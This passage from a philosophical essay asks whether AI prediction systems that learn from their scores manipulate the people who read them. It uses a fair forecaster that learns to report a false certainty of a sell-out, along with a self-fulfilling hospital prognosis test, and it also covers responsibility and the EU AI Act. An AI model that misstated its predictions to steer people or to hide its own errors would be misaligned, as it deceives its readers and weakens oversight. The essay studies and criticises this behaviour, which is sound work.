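The selected forecaster's forecast of 1 meets the added condition, because the program kept that number for its effect on readers. It is less clear that the forecast bypasses their reasoning. Someone who wants to go to the fair and reads that it will sell out has a sensible reason to buy early. But the true chance is 0.8, so any extra tickets people buy because of the exaggeration come from a false belief. The refitted forecaster's 0.5 doesn't mislead readers, and the program doesn't publish it for its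 effect on them.

It is a weak defence of the program to say that it kept the forecast of 1 because it drew a crowd, not because it misled people. If an honest forecast of 0.8 had drawn the same crowd, it would have scored better and the program would have kept it instead. But the same defence would excuse a swindler who would have told the truth if it had paid better.

Graff raises the practical objection that usually nobody can explain why a large neural network produced a particular output. The record of the selected forecaster's trials explains its output, but outsiders seldom have a comparable record for a commercial recommender.

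### Influence that doesn't care about reasons

Michael Klenk has argued that influence can be non-accidental without being intentional. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), he calls influence manipulative if it has a goal but the aim of revealing reasons to people doesn't explain the choice of method. The goal can be a function, as when a website's design makes a subscription hard to cancel. His definition can also cover people who offer good arguments. In an example he takes from Moti Gorin, a politician reasons carefully with voters only because she thinks it is the best way to win.

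The selected forecaster is completely indifferent in this sense, because its rule keeps whatever numbers score well, whether or not they help readers decide. If the function of its forecast of 1 is to draw a crowd, that forecast is manipulative on Klenk's view. The refitted forecaster is just as indifferent to its readers' reasons, but its forecast isn't manipulative because influencing readers isn't its function.

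Klenk suggests testing for indifference by comparing the method used with the one somebody would choose to reveal reasons. A forecaster trying to inform readers of the fair's chances would publish 0.5, the only number that is still accurate after publication. The selected forecaster publishes 1, so the test detects its indifference. But if readers reverse their response, the selected forecaster moves to 0.5, which is also accurate in that case. It then publishes the same number as a forecaster trying to inform readers, but only because 0.5 scores best.

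Klenk's definition still seems to count this accurate forecast as manipulative, although a reader seems to have little to complain about. We might object to the politician's attitude to her voters even when her arguments are good, but the program has no attitude. A parent who sings a baby to sleep also chooses a method because it works, not because it reveals reasons. Klenk acknowledges that his view risks being too broad, and he could limit it to people who can respond to reasons.

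### Four ingredients instead of a definition

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four features that definitions of manipulation may draw on, but doesn't propose a single definition. The selected forecaster's prediction of 1 has some of these features more clearly than others.

| Feature | What it means | Does the forecast of 1 have it? |
|---|---|---|
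| Incentive | The behaviour improves the system's score in training | Yes, its expected error is 0.20, against 0.25 for the accurate forecast |
| Intent | We can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves its objective | Doubtful, because it adapts by trial and error |
| Covertness | People are unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Partly, because readers see the number but not why the program kept it |
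| Harm | The person would have been better off without the behaviour | It depends on the reader and on what would have happened instead |

Whether the selected forecaster has intent depends on how we test for it. One definition that Carroll and colleagues review requires the system to foresee that its action will cause the result, which the selected forecaster can't do. They also suggest the adaptation test that Kenton and colleagues used to define agents, which the selected forecaster passes. Harm is also hard to judge, because the same forecast can help a family that would otherwise have missed the fair and hurt a man who panics and buys a ticket he can't afford.

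An incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may never learn to act on its incentive, and an untrained system with random settings has a remote chance of behaving manipulatively. Language models can also learn to manipulate by imitating the human writing they are trained on. Still, Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation learned in practice. Incentives are therefore an especially useful target for engineers, who can change how they score a forecaster without first agreeing on what manipulation is.

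### Acting for reasons that aren't your own

Graff tries to explain what is wrong with such influence without deciding whether to call it manipulation. In one example, Alice scrolls through photographs of friends at parties and begins to feel that her own life is dull. The site then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, because its algorithm has learned that people like her tend to click on such advertisements when they feel this way. She buys two tickets, though she had meant to spend her evenings learning French.

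Graff argues that running one's own life requires being able to act for good reasons and making decisions that fit one's wider commitments. On this view, online influence that predictably puts either of these at risk is wrong if the influencer could have refrained, unless something outweighs the wrong. The company is then negligent, like someone who exposes people to asbestos, even if nobody can prove that a particular person fell ill. The view does require evidence that the risk is real, and Graff concedes that research on social media and self-esteem, one proposed route to harm, is somewhat inconclusive.

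In the fair example, readers who buy because the program calls a sell-out "certain" act on a falsehood, but one hasty purchase a year hardly threatens their life plans. The town could predict the exaggeration if it knew how the program chose its forecasts, and it could score the forecasts differently. On Graff's view, the town would therefore do readers a small wrong.

The newspaper would do them the same wrong if it knew its faulty printing plate always produced a 1 and didn't replace it, although the plate isn't steering anyone. The wrong Graff describes doesn't depend on whether the influence has a purpose, but a purpose affects how people should respond. Replacing the plate solves the newspaper's problem, whereas the selected forecaster will return to 1 if someone corrects its number without changing how the program chooses it.

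Judging the influence one reader at a time can also hide how much it matters. Suppose 4,800 people would have come to a field that holds 5,000, and the exaggerated forecast persuades another 300 of the town's 10,000 readers to try for a ticket. The fair now sells out, though the forecast changed the plans of only 3% of readers. Whoever controls the forecast can decide whether the field fills, even though no single reader has much to complain about. A shift of the same size could decide a close election.

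### Predictions that hide their own errors

People usually correct a bad forecaster by comparing its forecasts with what happened, but this works poorly when the forecasts help make themselves true. Suppose a fault makes the fair program publish 0.1 or 0.9 at random, as in the coin-toss experiment. Sell-outs follow 74% of the high forecasts and only 26% of the low ones, so the forecasts appear to distinguish good years from bad. A careful statistician would conclude only that the program was somewhat overconfident.

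If the organisers had kept the forecasts private and used them only to decide how many toilets to hire, fairs would have sold out equally often after high and low forecasts, and the fault would soon have been obvious. The fault would also have shown if readers had responded in the opposite way, because only 26% of fairs would then have sold out after a high forecast.

Apparent success can also increase the influence that produced it. If readers came to trust the program more, so that the chance of selling out became 0.05 + 0.9p, 14% of fairs would sell out after a low forecast and 86% after a high one. The random numbers would seem even more accurate, and anyone who treated the new results as independent evidence would trust them more.

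The consequences are much worse in a hospital. In a hypothetical group of 100 coma patients, 36 would die even with continued treatment. A test predicts death for 40 patients, of whom 30 would die with treatment and 10 would recover. The doctors withdraw treatment from all 40, and they all die. The test's record for predicting death is now perfect, as it would have been if the hospital had chosen the 40 patients at random.

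BMJ's *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* (2021) argues that this problem exists even if the prediction changed no one's fate. If all 40 would have died anyway, the doctors still couldn't have learned that from the deaths. Later studies normally test a prognosis by looking for cases where the outcome differed from it, and here there are none.

The hospital can still see when the test wrongly predicts survival. Suppose the test predicts survival for the other 60 patients, who continue to receive treatment, and six of them die. The test's accuracy is 94%. To avoid such mistakes, the hospital makes the test more pessimistic, and it predicts death for 60 of the next 100 similar patients. These include the six it would have missed before and 14 others who would have recovered with treatment. All 60 die after the doctors withdraw treatment, and the other 40 survive. Accuracy has risen to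 100%, but deaths have risen from 46 to 60.

Comparing predicted deaths with actual deaths can sometimes reveal the problem. If the test had originally given each of the 40 patients a 75% chance of dying, 40 deaths would have looked suspicious. But engineers who refitted the test to the new results would raise the 75% to 100% and remove the warning. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) shows that medical prediction models can perform well after hospitals adopt them and still harm patients. The paper recommends evaluating such models by their effects on treatment decisions and patients, as well as by their accuracy.

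The doctors may still have been right to withdraw treatment. Some patients would not have wanted to survive with severe brain damage, and the doctors knew that death would follow. But those deaths shouldn't count as evidence that the test works. Better evidence could come from hospitals that continue treatment for longer, or from a period in which doctors don't see the test's results.

### Who is responsible?

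The fair program can't answer for its influence, since it has no values by which to judge what it does. Pepp and her co-authors call the algorithm itself the manipulator, but they conclude that companies have to take precautions before releasing one. A company can be responsible for manipulation it didn't intend, as a dog's owner can be for a bite. Carroll and colleagues also hold that designers remain responsible for safety even when their systems behave unpredictably.

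Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, argue that predictions which steer the world create new responsibilities for developers, deployers, regulators and policy-makers. These responsibilities are hard to divide, because everyone may have an honest excuse. Suppose the engineer of the fair's forecasting program knows that it keeps whichever forecast scores best, but thinks only the organisers see the forecasts. The newspaper's editor knows that thousands of people read them, but thinks the program just fits past attendance. Neither can foresee that the program will learn to exploit its readers. The town employs the engineer and supplies the editor with forecasts, so it could have put the two facts together.

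That excuse gets weaker with time. The town might reasonably have missed the problem in the first year, but after ten years of "certain" sell-outs, only eight of which happened, it should have asked questions. The hospital will never get such a warning from its records, so it has a duty to check the test before relying on it, while doctors can still find out what happens to patients when the prediction doesn't affect their treatment.

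Designers are responsible for how they score a predictor and for telling its users what that scoring rewards. Those who deploy it decide who sees the predictions and what happens next, and they can run trials or switch it off. They usually carry the most responsibility because they are best placed to learn about both the system and its setting, but they carry less if the designers misled them. The duties of people who act on a prediction vary widely. Someone buying a ticket may trust the newspaper, but a doctor deciding whether to withdraw treatment should ask what evidence there is that the test is right.

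Regulators can require these checks, and for many systems they may have to. A platform that profits from its influence has little reason to measure it, and outsiders usually can't run the experiments without the platform's permission.

### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation without always requiring that anyone aimed to change people's behaviour. Article 5(1)(a), as adopted in 2024, covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" and techniques that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". The ban applies where a technique has "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group. The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

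The words "or the effect" mean that a distortion can count even if nobody intended it. But an effect alone isn't enough, because the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treat the technique and the "objective or effect" as separate parts of the ban. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that the conditions are cumulative, so the ban applies only to a system that meets all of them. One condition is that the practice causes harm or is reasonably likely to, and an explanatory recital in the EU AI Act describes this harm as significant.

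The meaning of "purposefully" depends on the same philosophical dispute. If it means that a person set out to manipulate, the ban on manipulative techniques still requires an intention, even though the distortion itself can be unintended. If a purpose can be a function, as Klenk and the selection account allow, a technique that a system learned through trial and error might qualify. The grammar also leaves it unclear whether "purposefully" applies to "deceptive". Of the three descriptions, "deceptive" would be the easiest to apply to the selected forecaster's 1, because the 1 is false. It isn't subliminal, since readers can see it.

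The ban probably wouldn't cover the fair forecast anyway, because buying an unnecessary ticket isn't a significant harm. A dangerous crush at an overcrowded fair would be, but a court would still have to find that the forecast had impaired people's ability to make an informed decision.

The ban fits the hospital even less well, although the harm there is far greater. Patients in a coma make no decisions, but the test could distort their doctors' decisions, and the Act also covers harm to people other than the decision-maker. Even so, a test whose result is reported openly and in good faith doesn't seem subliminal, manipulative or deceptive. Other laws on medical products and negligence may apply, but a family would probably have to show that the patient could have recovered, and they can't establish that from the hospital's records.
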